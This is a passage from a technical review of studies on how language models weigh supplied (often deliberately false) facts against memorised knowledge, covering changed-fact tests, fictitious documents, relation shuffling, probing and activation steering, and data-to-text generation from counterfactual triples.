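Choosing substitutes means trading one of these errors against the other. If tails are drawn from all 100,000 or so entities in the graph, few will be true by accident, but many will be of the wrong type. Drawing only from tails of the same relation makes nearly all of them the right type, but more will be true or at least plausible. Researchers can reject entities that the graph already links to the head, as Raman and colleagues did. They can also check with a no-knowledge run, because a model that already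 gives the substitute some probability without the triple may have learned that the fact is true.

### When the false evidence is coherent

The Washington Monument example is part of a wider objection. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* argues that replacing single words produces incoherent text, which a model can easily recognise as wrong, so such tests overstate how much models resist supplied facts. To check this, the researchers wrote whole false passages and compared them with word-substituted ones on the same models.

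The researchers took the answer that a model gave from memory, such as Demis Hassabis for the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, and replaced it with another entity of the same type, such as Jeff Dean. They then asked ChatGPT to make up a passage supporting the new answer. A separate program checked that each passage entailed its answer. The researchers reviewed 200 of its verdicts by hand and found 99% correct. After this check and the test for firm memories, 7,947 PopQA questions remained for ChatGPT and 9,544 for GPT-4.

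With word substitution, the models often kept their remembered answer despite instructions to use the text. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 did so especially often, and larger open models did so more than smaller ones from the same family. With the newly written passages, the same models mostly gave the false answer. With two such passages per PopQA question, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 15.8% for PaLM2 and between 1.7% and 4.6% for the five open models. The researchers read 50 cases in which a model had kept its remembered answer and found that most involved common sense that is hard to override or passages that did not directly contradict the memory.

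On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, the ratio varied much more. It was 2.6% for ChatGPT but 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. Even when given coherent evidence, a model sometimes keeps the answer it would have given without it.

The contrast on PopQA is strong evidence that the form of the false text matters, but weaker evidence that coherence is the reason, because the new passages also differed in other ways. One passage, which gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's official website, describes a royal palace in the city and mentions museums and galleries. A sentence with one word replaced would usually contain less detail, and the citation is an appeal to authority. Isolating the effect of coherence would have required passages of the same length that read smoothly but offered no extra support.

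*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes the difference between these results and those of Longpre and colleagues to the quality of the evidence. The two studies used very different models, and only one offered a choice of answers, so their figures alone can't show whether this explanation is right. The comparison within *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* is more convincing because it used the same models throughout.

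It is hard to say which of the two results applies to SURGE. The triple (Moby Dick, written by, Jane Austen) contains no leftover clue like the Washington Monument, but the dialogue might. If the user has just said how much they like Melville, the triple will clash with the conversation. A triple also provides no supporting detail, so it is closer to the short statements in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz". Putting "Definitely" before those statements made them more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones. This suggests that asserting a triple more firmly would do little to change which author a model names.

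### How far the new value is from the truth

Wu and colleagues varied how far the changed fact was from the true one. They used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They multiplied most of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and shifted years by up to a century. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

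Models followed the document less as the value moved further from the original. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It accepted 45 mg when the document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. GPT-4o would therefore appear to follow its input in a test that used only the smaller change, and to ignore it in one that used only the tenfold change.

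An absurd substitute can also reveal the original answer. Without a document, GPT-4o said that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, which is correct. It probably either worked this out from the distorted name or was reminded of it by the name. Either way, the substitute led to the original answer, so counting that answer as a sign that the model disregarded its input would be misleading.

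The next table covers cases in which only one source, the model's memory or the document, was right. In the first three columns of figures, the model had answered correctly without the document, and the document was false. In the last column, the model had answered wrongly without the document, and the document was correct. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False document: kept own answer | False document: used document | False document: neither | Correct document: used document |
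|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o used correct documents almost equally often, but GPT-4o used false ones about twice as often as Claude Opus. A test that used only changed facts would therefore make GPT-4o seem much better at following its input. Part of the gap between how often the models used false and correct documents probably comes from the choice of questions, since models were often less sure of answers they initially got wrong. But this applies to both models, so it does not easily explain why they differ much more on false documents than on correct ones.

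When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the input, the share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted the false answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and the share in which it kept its own rose from 35.5% to 53.5%. GPT-4 relied on the document less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when the prompt forbade it to use previous knowledge. With the first prompt, its reliance also fell more steeply as its confidence rose. A changed-fact score measured with a single triple and a strict instruction may therefore be higher than the model would achieve in ordinary use.

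All six of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the plausibility of a falsehood still affects newer ones. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment that tested GPT-5.2 on tasks that called for memorised knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the input contained a highly plausible conflicting text. A false text can therefore still easily mislead a capable model with a good memory.

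*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions that require combining a changed fact with a memorised one, such as where the author of *Moby Dick* was born if Jane Austen had written it. Some answers ignored the changed fact, while others relied on it so heavily that they failed to use the memorised fact.

Researchers can also ask a model directly to judge whether the supplied fact is true. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models label each set of triples as factual, counterfactual or fictional. Larger models labelled them more accurately, but texts written from the counterfactual triples were rated only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. In a changed-fact test, a researcher could use such labels to compare the substitutes a model labelled counterfactual with those it labelled factual.

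### Invented names and paired documents

Researchers can invent names, much as Sheikhi and colleagues did with labels such as "Person1", so that the supplied facts aren't accidentally true and the model has no existing memories about the names. Such a test measures how well a model reads, but it can't show what the model would do if the supplied facts contradicted its memory.

A researcher could also use two copies of a document that differ in one fact.

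Suppose one copy says Austen wrote the novel and the other says Dickens did. A model that ignores the copies gives Austen the same probability, *p*, in both cases, and Dickens the same probability, *r*. The chance that it answers both copies correctly is *pr*. Since *p* and *r* can't add up to more than 1, this chance is at most 1/4, and it is close to 0 if both names are unlikely. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it can't get both right. With only the Austen copy, a model that happened to favour Austen could score perfectly without using the text.

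In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of pairs to whole documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then replaced all the names, dates and numbers with invented ones of the same type, producing ten fictitious versions of each document. The real and fictitious documents have the same structure, and the questions require the same reasoning steps.

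Rules kept the fictitious documents believable. Events had to stay in the same order, parts had to add up to their totals, and numbers had to stay within a reasonable range (a person could not live to 800, for example). The researchers checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure the new names didn't belong to anything real. An AI agent drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the questions and answers. The work took about 200 hours, or two hours per document, which is far more effort than replacing a tail at random.

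The table shows results for five of the nine models. The last column gives the share of wrong answers to fictitious reasoning questions in which the model gave the answer from the real document.

| Model | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, fictitious (%) | Difference (points) | Errors that repeat the real answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.3 |
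| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%. The overall figures include questions that the document doesn't answer and questions whose answer is the same in both versions. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the document, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the drop was statistically significant for all nine models, compared with three of the nine when the answer stayed the same.

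More reasoning did not remove the effect. The version of OLMo-3 that writes out its reasoning before answering was 15.00 points more accurate than the ordinary version on real documents, where the facts were familiar, and 12.62 points more accurate on fictitious ones.

If a model fails after a researcher changes one name in a real document, the researcher can't tell whether the model's memory overrode the new name or the model handles unfamiliar material less well. In a completely fictitious document, the model has no remembered fact about the subject, so the drop of 6.5 to 8.1 points measures the loss of familiarity without a direct conflict with memory. Some of the drop may have nothing to do with remembered facts, since an invented name can be harder to read and reproduce than a common one. Accuracy also fell for most models when the document stated the answer outright and the model only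 had to find it, which fits this explanation.

Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the entities, which brings the conflict back. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose from zero to about half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. If unfamiliar names were the only difficulty, accuracy should have been lowest when every name was new. The researchers attribute the extra loss at intermediate shares to conflict between the changed details and what the models had memorised about the remaining real entities. This is plausible, although a document that mixes real and invented entities may also be confusing for other reasons.

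The last column of the table shows that models rarely recited the real answer when they failed on a fictitious document. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this happened in only about six or seven of 325 errors. But a document in which every name is new contains little that would prompt a model to recall the Apollo programme. The triple (Moby Dick, written by, Jane Austen) still contains the title, which would prompt it to recall Melville. Models could therefore recite the real answer much more often when only the answer is changed, so MemoReason's figures don't contradict the higher memorisation ratios from tests of that kind.

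Triples would allow the same separation. A researcher could give a model the true triple, the triple with a substitute tail, and a triple with an invented book and author, adjusting the dialogue to match. Suppose the model names the supplied author in 95% of replies with the true triple, 90% with the invented one and 70% with the substitute. Familiarity would account for about 5 points, and conflict with memory for about 20. If the figure for the substitute were also 90%, the model would have shown no resistance to the changed fact, and the researcher would need a no-knowledge run to tell whether it had remembered Melville at all.

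## Whether naming the new entity shows that the fact was used

A model can repeat both entities of a triple while getting the relation wrong. Suppose the supplied triple is "Moby Dick disliked by Jane Austen" and the model replies "Moby Dick was written by Jane Austen". The reply shares five of its seven words with the six-word triple, so its KF1 is 10/13, or 0.77. The correct reply "Jane Austen hated it" shares only her name and scores 4/10, or 0.40. Counting the names would not reveal the mistake either, because the false reply contains the supplied entity.

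The changed-fact test rarely exposes this error, because it changes the tail and keeps the relation. Given a novel and a novelist, most readers would guess that the novelist wrote the novel. A model that ignores the words "written by" and guesses the relation from the two names would still name Jane Austen as the author of Moby Dick, and the test would count this as following the fact.

Relation extraction programs, which identify the relation between two entities in a sentence, have taken this shortcut before. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues cite earlier findings that such programs memorised patterns in the entity names and ignored the rest of the sentence.

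### Keeping the names and changing the relation

In *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*, a talk at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL, Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026) kept both entities and changed only the relation. They gave each model a triple in three forms. The intact form used the correct label, such as "starred_actor" between Iron Man and Robert Downey Jr. The shuffled form used a wrong label, such as "written_by", and the third form listed the two names with no relation. The rest of the prompt, which stayed the same, gave the topic of the dialogue and told the model to use the knowledge to continue the conversation in one to three sentences.

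The triples came from 3,216 test turns of OpenDialKG, with 175 relations, and 778 turns of a new dataset, WoW-KG, with 219 relations. Okonkwo and Arpinar built WoW-KG by adding triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, to Wizard of Wikipedia. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families, all released in 2024.

Their Relation Sensitivity Score (RSS) measures how much the wording of the reply changes when the relation does:

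RSS = 1 − ROUGE-L(reply to intact triple, reply to shuffled triple)

It is 0 if the two replies have the same words in the same order and 1 if they have no words in common. They also calculated this difference between the replies to the intact triple and to the bare names, and divided RSS by the result. A ratio of 1 means that a wrong relation changed the reply as much as removing the relation did.

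| Model | OpenDialKG | WoW-KG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.932 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.978 | 0.922 |

Okonkwo and Arpinar conclude that the models mostly used the entities and made little use of the relations, and that larger models do this more because they know more about the entities. The larger model had the higher ratio in five of the six comparisons, but on WoW-KG Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-7B. The correlations they give for the explanation are weak (−0.108 on OpenDialKG and −0.071 on WoW-KG) and leave about 99% of the variation unexplained.

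The form of the labels might also matter. *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations* (2026) argues that models reason better over well-organised natural language than over bare symbols, so a model might ignore the label "starred_actor" but use the sentence "Robert Downey Jr. starred in Iron Man". The labels in WoW-KG are more abstract than those in OpenDialKG, yet the average ratio was about 0.89 in both. This comparison tests the idea only weakly, because neither set used full sentences.

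### Why a ratio near 1 is ambiguous

When Okonkwo and Arpinar introduce the three forms, they predict that a model that uses relations will change its reply when the relation is wrong. But when they interpret the ratio, they expect it to be near 0 for such a model. A ratio near 0 would require almost identical replies to the intact and shuffled triples, which they expect from a model that ignores the relation.

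A model that reads relations perfectly could even have a ratio above 1. It would probably guess from the names Iron Man and Robert Downey Jr. alone that he starred in the film, and write much the same reply as before, but it would write a different reply if the supplied fact were that he wrote the film.

Replies can also differ by chance. Suppose RSS averages 0.54 and the difference after removing the relation averages 0.60, which gives a ratio of 0.90. If two replies to the same intact prompt also differ by 0.54, changing the relation had no measurable effect, but if they differ by 0.10, most of the change came from the new relation. The ratio is 0.90 in both cases, so only a second run on the intact prompt could distinguish chance variation from the effect of the new relation.

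Okonkwo and Arpinar's slides report no such run. They also leave out the average RSS and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *TempPerturb-Eval* (Zhou and Mulhem, 2026) uses a more suitable design for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It alters the documents in three ways, varies the temperature and runs each model several times.

Okonkwo and Arpinar present a statistical test as evidence that their result is not noise. For every model on both datasets, shuffling changed replies significantly less than removing the relation did. But the test compares the two altered prompts only with each other, not with a repeat of the intact prompt. Removing the relation also changed the prompt's layout from an arrow between two names to a plain list, which could account for the extra difference.

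Even with a repeated run, ROUGE-L would still measure wording rather than meaning. "Robert Downey Jr. starred in Iron Man" has an RSS of only 0.23 with "Robert Downey Jr. wrote Iron Man", which makes a different claim, but 0.54 with "Iron Man stars Robert Downey Jr.", which makes the same claim. A further control would replace the relation label with a synonym, such as "cast_member" for "starred_actor". If the synonym changed the replies as much as a wrong relation did, the score would be measuring sensitivity to wording.

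### What the examples and the human raters add

In one example from the talk, the intact triple gave the genre of the book *Blood Promise* as young-adult fiction, and the shuffled one gave young-adult fiction as its "starred actors". The model wrote the same sentence both times, calling the book a young-adult fantasy novel in the Vampire Academy series by Richelle Mead. The GPT-style fluency of that sentence makes it hard to see how little the label affected it. The series and the author were not in the triple, so they probably came from memory. But a careful human reader would also have treated the "starred actors" label as an error, because a genre can't star in anything.

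In another example, the shuffled triple linked the film *The Apostle* to Robert Duvall by "sport played". The reply moved from Duvall's writing and directing to his acting, including baseball-related roles. Okonkwo and Arpinar count this as confusion caused by the label's wording, but the relation did change the content of the reply, and the model arguably responded as well as it could to a nonsensical fact.

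Three people also compared GPT-4o's replies for 100 OpenDialKG turns without knowing which triple each was based on. In 58% of cases they couldn't tell which reply came from the corrupted triple, but they preferred the reply based on the intact triple 53% of the time and the other 8% of the time. If the relation had made no difference, they should have preferred each about equally often, so the correct relation seems to have improved a good share of the replies.

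Okonkwo and Arpinar put more weight on the turns with an RSS of 0, where raters failed to detect the corruption 95% of the time. An RSS of 0 means that the two replies match word for word, so raters had nothing to detect. The result is not evidence about the turns where the replies differed.

The experiment therefore shows that models sometimes ignore a wrong relation, but not that they generally ignore relations. A more direct test would check which relation the reply asserts. A researcher could use invented names and tell a model in one run that a person wrote a book, and in another that the same person illustrated it. As with paired documents, a model that always made the same guess would get at least one wrong.

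With real names, a follow-up question can also test whether the model used the fact. Suppose the question is when the author of Moby Dick died. After the triple "Moby Dick written by Jane Austen", a model that uses the fact should answer 1817, the year Austen died. After "Moby Dick disliked by Jane Austen", it should answer 1891, the year Melville died. Neither year appears in the triples, so the model can't copy its answer from them.

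Recent models can use the relation in a supplied fact when a question requires it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not have reached its high accuracy on the fictitious documents in *MemoReason* by repeating conspicuous names, because three of the four types of question require arithmetic, reasoning about time or some other inference. Tighidet and colleagues report that the unfamiliar material hurt performance most on inference questions, with drops of around 10% when the answer changed with the document, compared with 4.7% to 7.2% on arithmetic for the six models that did significantly worse on it. Open conversation does not require a model to use the relation, so a model may not use it there even if it can.

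### When false facts work as well as true ones

Researchers often credit an improvement to the facts they added, though something else about the added material may have caused it. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*, tested this for facts added during training. They trained one set of models on true facts and others on the same material with most of the facts made false, then compared them on ordinary language tasks.

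Cao and colleagues used three older models. BERT learned from about 14.5 million Wikipedia paragraphs, 93% of which they had altered. ERNIE combined text with vectors learned from Wikidata, and K-Adapter trained an add-on module to classify relations from Wikidata. The alterations replaced an entity either with another of the same type, making Bill Gates the head of Apple, or with one of a different type, making Microsoft the head of Apple.

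The first rows for BERT and ERNIE give their scores on LAMA, a test in which a model fills in the missing word of a factual sentence. The other rows show tasks the models were trained further on.

| Model and task | True facts | False, same type | False, other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: LAMA | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
| BERT: Natural Questions | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
| BERT: checking claims (FEVER) | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
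| ERNIE: LAMA | 29.21 | 25.31 | 25.67 |
| ERNIE: relations (TACRED) | 66.86 | 66.31 | 66.57 |
| ERNIE: relations (FewRel) | 88.41 | 86.88 | 85.15 |
| K-Adapter: CosmosQA | 80.04 | 79.52 | 79.99 |

BERT learned the false facts, since its LAMA score fell by more than half. One altered model completed "Lorde was born in" with "Disney", the answer given in its training text. Yet its score on Natural Questions hardly changed. FewRel was the only task with a statistically significant drop, which Cao and colleagues attribute to overlap between FewRel and the facts ERNIE had learned, since both come from Wikidata.

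Each figure averages five training runs. On Natural Questions the unaltered model's scores varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so a sizeable effect would have shown. But on CosmosQA they varied by 0.7 points or more, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Some tasks also make little use of the altered facts. For example, a program can recognise that "Bill Gates" is a person's name whatever company he is supposed to run.

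The altered text kept its grammar and most of its wording, which was evidently enough to produce most of the gains that earlier studies had credited to factual knowledge. Raman and colleagues' results with rewired graphs suggest the same for facts supplied in the input. Gold triples may likewise raise a dialogue model's score by steering its replies to the right topic or supplying names to mention. The SURGE experiment partly guards against this by making the tail entities false, but it never changes the relations. SURGE's contrastive version may have scored a higher KF1 by copying names more reliably, without making better use of the relations between them.

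Higher scores can also hide new errors. Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *Better Scores, Worse Grounding*, found that further training raised the main score of dialogue fact-checking programs in all 18 comparisons, but also turned some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

### Predicting the source from a model's activations

In all these tests, researchers infer what happened inside the model from the text it produces. Those with access to the model can also examine its activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each piece of text. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from these vectors.

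Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes on four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether an answer would come from the input or from memory. They first ran each model without supplied facts to get its remembered answers, then contradicted each one with a substitute that the model considered very unlikely. A typical prompt stated that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, then asked the model to complete "Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They labelled each case by whether the model gave the substitute or its remembered answer, and discarded cases where it gave neither.

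The probes were trained on some groups of relations and tested on a different group, with equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would be right half the time. The best accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, using activations at the relation in the unfinished sentence. Accuracy was already above chance at the substitute, before the model reached the sentence it had to complete. Probes on the first piece of the prompt, where no conflict had yet appeared, did no better than guessing, which makes it unlikely that the probes merely recognised the subject.

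*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) reports related signals in Llama3-8B. Probes detected the conflict more reliably with each layer up to the 14th. In later layers, the distribution of activations differed depending on which source the model went on to use.

Such probes could help where the changed-fact test can't, by identifying the source of an answer when the supplied fact is true and the model also remembers it. But the probes were trained on conflicts between the two sources, where the answer reveals which one the model used. When both sources agree, the output wouldn't show whether the probes still worked.

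They also don't show whether the model used the relation. Tighidet and colleagues labelled an answer as coming from the input whenever it matched the substitute. A model that only copied "Japan" would get the same label as one that used the citizenship relation.

### A direction that shifts the balance between input and memory

A probe shows that activations contain information about the source, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

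Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to obey an instruction either to follow a false statement or to ignore it. Told that the capital of France is London, the model had to answer "London" under one instruction and "Paris" under the other. They then looked for a single direction in the activations that carried this choice. If *h* is the activation vector at the end of the prompt and *u* is a vector of length 1 along that direction, they replaced *h* with

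*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u* + *cu*

This replaces the value of *h* along *u* with the number *c*. They made the change only in the 16th of 32 layers and removed the instruction from the prompt. The model tended to answer from the statement when *c* = 6 and from memory when *c* = −6.

A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both settings. The trained model got 83% of pairs right with this direction, compared with 95% with the written instruction. With the same direction, the ordinary chat version of the model, which had never trained on the task, got 73% right. Minder and colleagues take this as evidence that the mechanism existed before they trained the model. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

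They also report that both the training and the direction worked better when the answer was in the input. It was easier to get a model to accept "(5+1)/2 = 7" than to get it to accept "5+1 = 8" and work out the consequence. A direction that makes a model repeat a supplied answer may therefore do less to make it use a supplied fact.

Later studies disagree about how general such directions are. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the difference between average activations for questions alone and for the same questions after a conflicting passage. On NQ-Swap, this direction raised the share of answers that gave only the substitute from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Minder and colleagues' method reached 46.1% and 52.3% on the same two models. The new direction also improved results on tasks with retrieved documents,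 long conversations and explicit rules.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. In code generation, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that success depended on both the task and the model. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) applied the idea to six models that read images and text, and raised their average pair accuracy from 14.7 to 37.7. It warns that its direction comes from training, so the result doesn't show that the original models could already be steered.

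Steering a model along a direction also doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this with false claims worded either confidently ("The grass is definitely purple") or as an unverified rumour. Models followed the confident version more often. Shih and colleagues then swapped the values that the two prompts naturally produced along a direction linked to this difference, and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

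The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions had almost no effect. These percentages sum the effects of both exchanges, from confident to doubtful and from doubtful to confident, so a complete reversal would count as 200%. On average, one exchange closed 15% to 34% of the gap, depending on the model. The direction affects the choice, but much of the choice depends on something else.

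It also transferred poorly. On questions about materials, a direction learned from questions about colours closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57%. On facts about countries and US states, activations could be used to predict almost perfectly how confident the claim was, but exchanging values in any single layer hardly changed the answers. This doesn't contradict Lou and colleagues, who chose the intervention strength that gave the best effect. A strong enough intervention may change the answer even along a direction that matters little in normal use.

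A model can also contain information about a relation without using it. *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) gave three small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", along with facts about shapes. The models' activations encoded whether the two colours matched, and did so about as strongly when the question was about shapes as when it was about colours. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the same vector for this relation helped the model choose the right answer with one kind of prompt and hindered it with another.

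For a supplied triple, a researcher could run one prompt that says Jane Austen wrote Moby Dick and another that says she disliked it, then swap the activations at the relation. If the model stopped naming her as the author on the first prompt and started on the second, the relation would have helped cause the answer. This method needs access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial systems and have to rely on pairs of relations and follow-up questions instead.

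## What models do when told to write from false facts

A score on changed facts can be used to judge ordinary use only if a model handles false facts much as it handles true ones. Researchers can check this by giving a model true and false versions of the same facts and comparing the texts it writes. Most studies of this kind ask the model to turn a set of triples into a sentence or short paragraph, a task that calls for little beyond the supplied facts.

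### Early comparisons of true, false and invented triples

In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) 70 small graphs about people from Wikidata. Each graph had seven triples and came in three versions. The factual version kept the real entities. For the counterfactual version, a program swapped entities at random for others of the same class, and sorted the dates so that fewer people had a death date earlier than their birth date. For the fictional version, GPT-3 made up the entities.

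Axelsson and Skantze then checked by hand whether ChatGPT's text stated each triple, left it out or contradicted it. They had first asked crowd-workers to do this, but the workers agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

| Version | Stated | Left out | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 |

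ChatGPT contradicted the factual triples slightly more often than the counterfactual ones, by 17 to 12, though that difference could easily be chance. If it had been restoring remembered facts, it should have contradicted the counterfactual triples most often. The only statistically significant differences were between the factual and fictional versions, mainly because ChatGPT left out more of the invented facts. It also added unsupported details, such as a spouse who survived the person, to 12 of the 70 factual texts, 10 of the counterfactual texts and 9 of the fictional texts.

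The GEM shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same data, repeated the comparison in 2024 with a wider range of systems. Half of the triples came from WebNLG, a public dataset that several teams had used for training, and half were new triples from Wikidata (Mille, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024, *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation and Summarization*). People and four language models rated the texts on a seven-point scale (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*). The table gives the average English ratings for whether a text contained *only* information from the triples.

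| System | How it writes | People: factual → counterfactual | Language models: factual → counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Mixtral-8x7B with retrieved examples | 5.88 → 5.33 | 6.86 → 6.66 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Mistral-7B | 5.82 → 5.54 | 6.88 → 6.80 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral-7B | 5.52 → 5.09 | 6.79 → 6.60 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama2-7B | 4.91 → 4.49 | 6.69 → 6.58 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules, then T5 | 4.63 → 4.06 | 5.96 → 5.79 |
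| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 → 5.19 | 6.73 → 6.68 |

RDFpyrealb, in the last row, serves as a control because it fills in handwritten grammar rules and has no memorised facts to substitute for the supplied ones. People rated its texts only 0.08 points lower on counterfactual triples, which suggests that they rarely marked a text down just for being false. The five systems that use a language model lost 0.45 points on average, so their texts probably got worse.

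Conflict with memory explains only part of that loss. On fictional triples, for which the models had memorised no conflicting facts, the same five systems lost about 0.35 points on average. Unfamiliar material therefore seems to account for most of the drop, as in *MemoReason*. But SaarLST lost 0.55 points on counterfactual triples and only 0.12 on fictional ones, which is consistent with its models drawing on memorised facts. OSU CompLing lost more on the fictional triples. The factual ratings may also be somewhat inflated, because some systems had trained on WebNLG.

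Ratings by the language-model judges fell by only 0.15 points for the same five systems, a third of the drop in human ratings. Nearly all of the models' ratings were close to the maximum of 7, which left little room for differences.

Mille and colleagues also measured how closely the texts matched new human-written ones, using BLEU and similar word-overlap scores, and the results were different again. On the Wikidata triples, DCU-NLG-PBN's BLEU score rose from 23.96 with factual triples to 30.34 with counterfactual ones, and most other systems also scored higher. Mille and colleagues could not explain the rise. People describing nonsensical facts may stay close to the wording of the triples, which would make their texts easier to match. Whatever the reason, a higher overlap score with false facts does not necessarily mean that the model followed them better.

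### A test with Czech and Slovak facts

The most thorough comparison so far is *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, which Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues at Charles University in Prague completed in 2026. They expected models to make more mistakes with facts that contradicted what the models had memorised.

The researchers started from questions that native speakers had written about Czech and Slovak topics on Wikipedia. A language model turned each question and its answer into one to nine triples, giving 1,023 factual sets. For 912 of these, the researchers also made a counterfactual set and a fictional set. They made the counterfactual sets by randomly swapping subjects and objects for others of the same type, and the fictional sets by using invented names. Nine open models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, then wrote a sentence or two from each set in English,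 Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. Each model produced 11,388 texts.

The prompt required the models to use only the information in the triples, leave nothing out, and preserve every number, date and value exactly.

To measure how plausible each set was to a model, Kochelka and colleagues separately asked the model to label the set as factual, counterfactual or fictional. They asked five times with some randomness and took the most common label. The smallest models got 33% to 36% of the labels right, about the same as random guessing, and the best model, gpt-oss-120b, got 54%.

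Another model, Kimi K3, then rated how faithful each text was to its triples on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages below cover all four languages but only the 912 sets that had all three versions.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

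The overall gap between the factual and counterfactual sets was 0.049 points. The gap was statistically significant, but the researchers consider it too small to support the idea that models resist supplied facts that contradict memorised ones.

However, the gap is less negligible than it looks, because an average over a five-point scale can easily hide rare but important errors. Under the judge's instructions, a text whose only error was one wrong entity would normally get a 4. If every extra error were of this kind, a gap of 0.049 would mean that about five more texts in every hundred had one wrong entity.

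Some of the texts were also unlikely to show an effect. Small models averaged only 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, mostly because they failed to write in the language at all, and such a text gets a low score whether its triples are true or false. The local facts may also have made an effect harder to detect, since Kochelka and colleagues chose them because the models were less likely to remember them.

The labels help with this last problem, because they show which sets each model classified as false. Large models averaged 4.94 on sets they had labelled factual and 4.92 on sets they had labelled counterfactual. Three of the four medium models also scored higher on the sets they had labelled factual, and the fourth scored about the same on both. The difference was largest for Llama 4 Scout, at 4.82 against 4.68. The combined average for medium models was nevertheless higher on sets labelled counterfactual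 (4.80 against 4.72), because Gemma 4 E4B, the weakest of the four, labelled 92% of the sets factual and so pulled down the average for that label.

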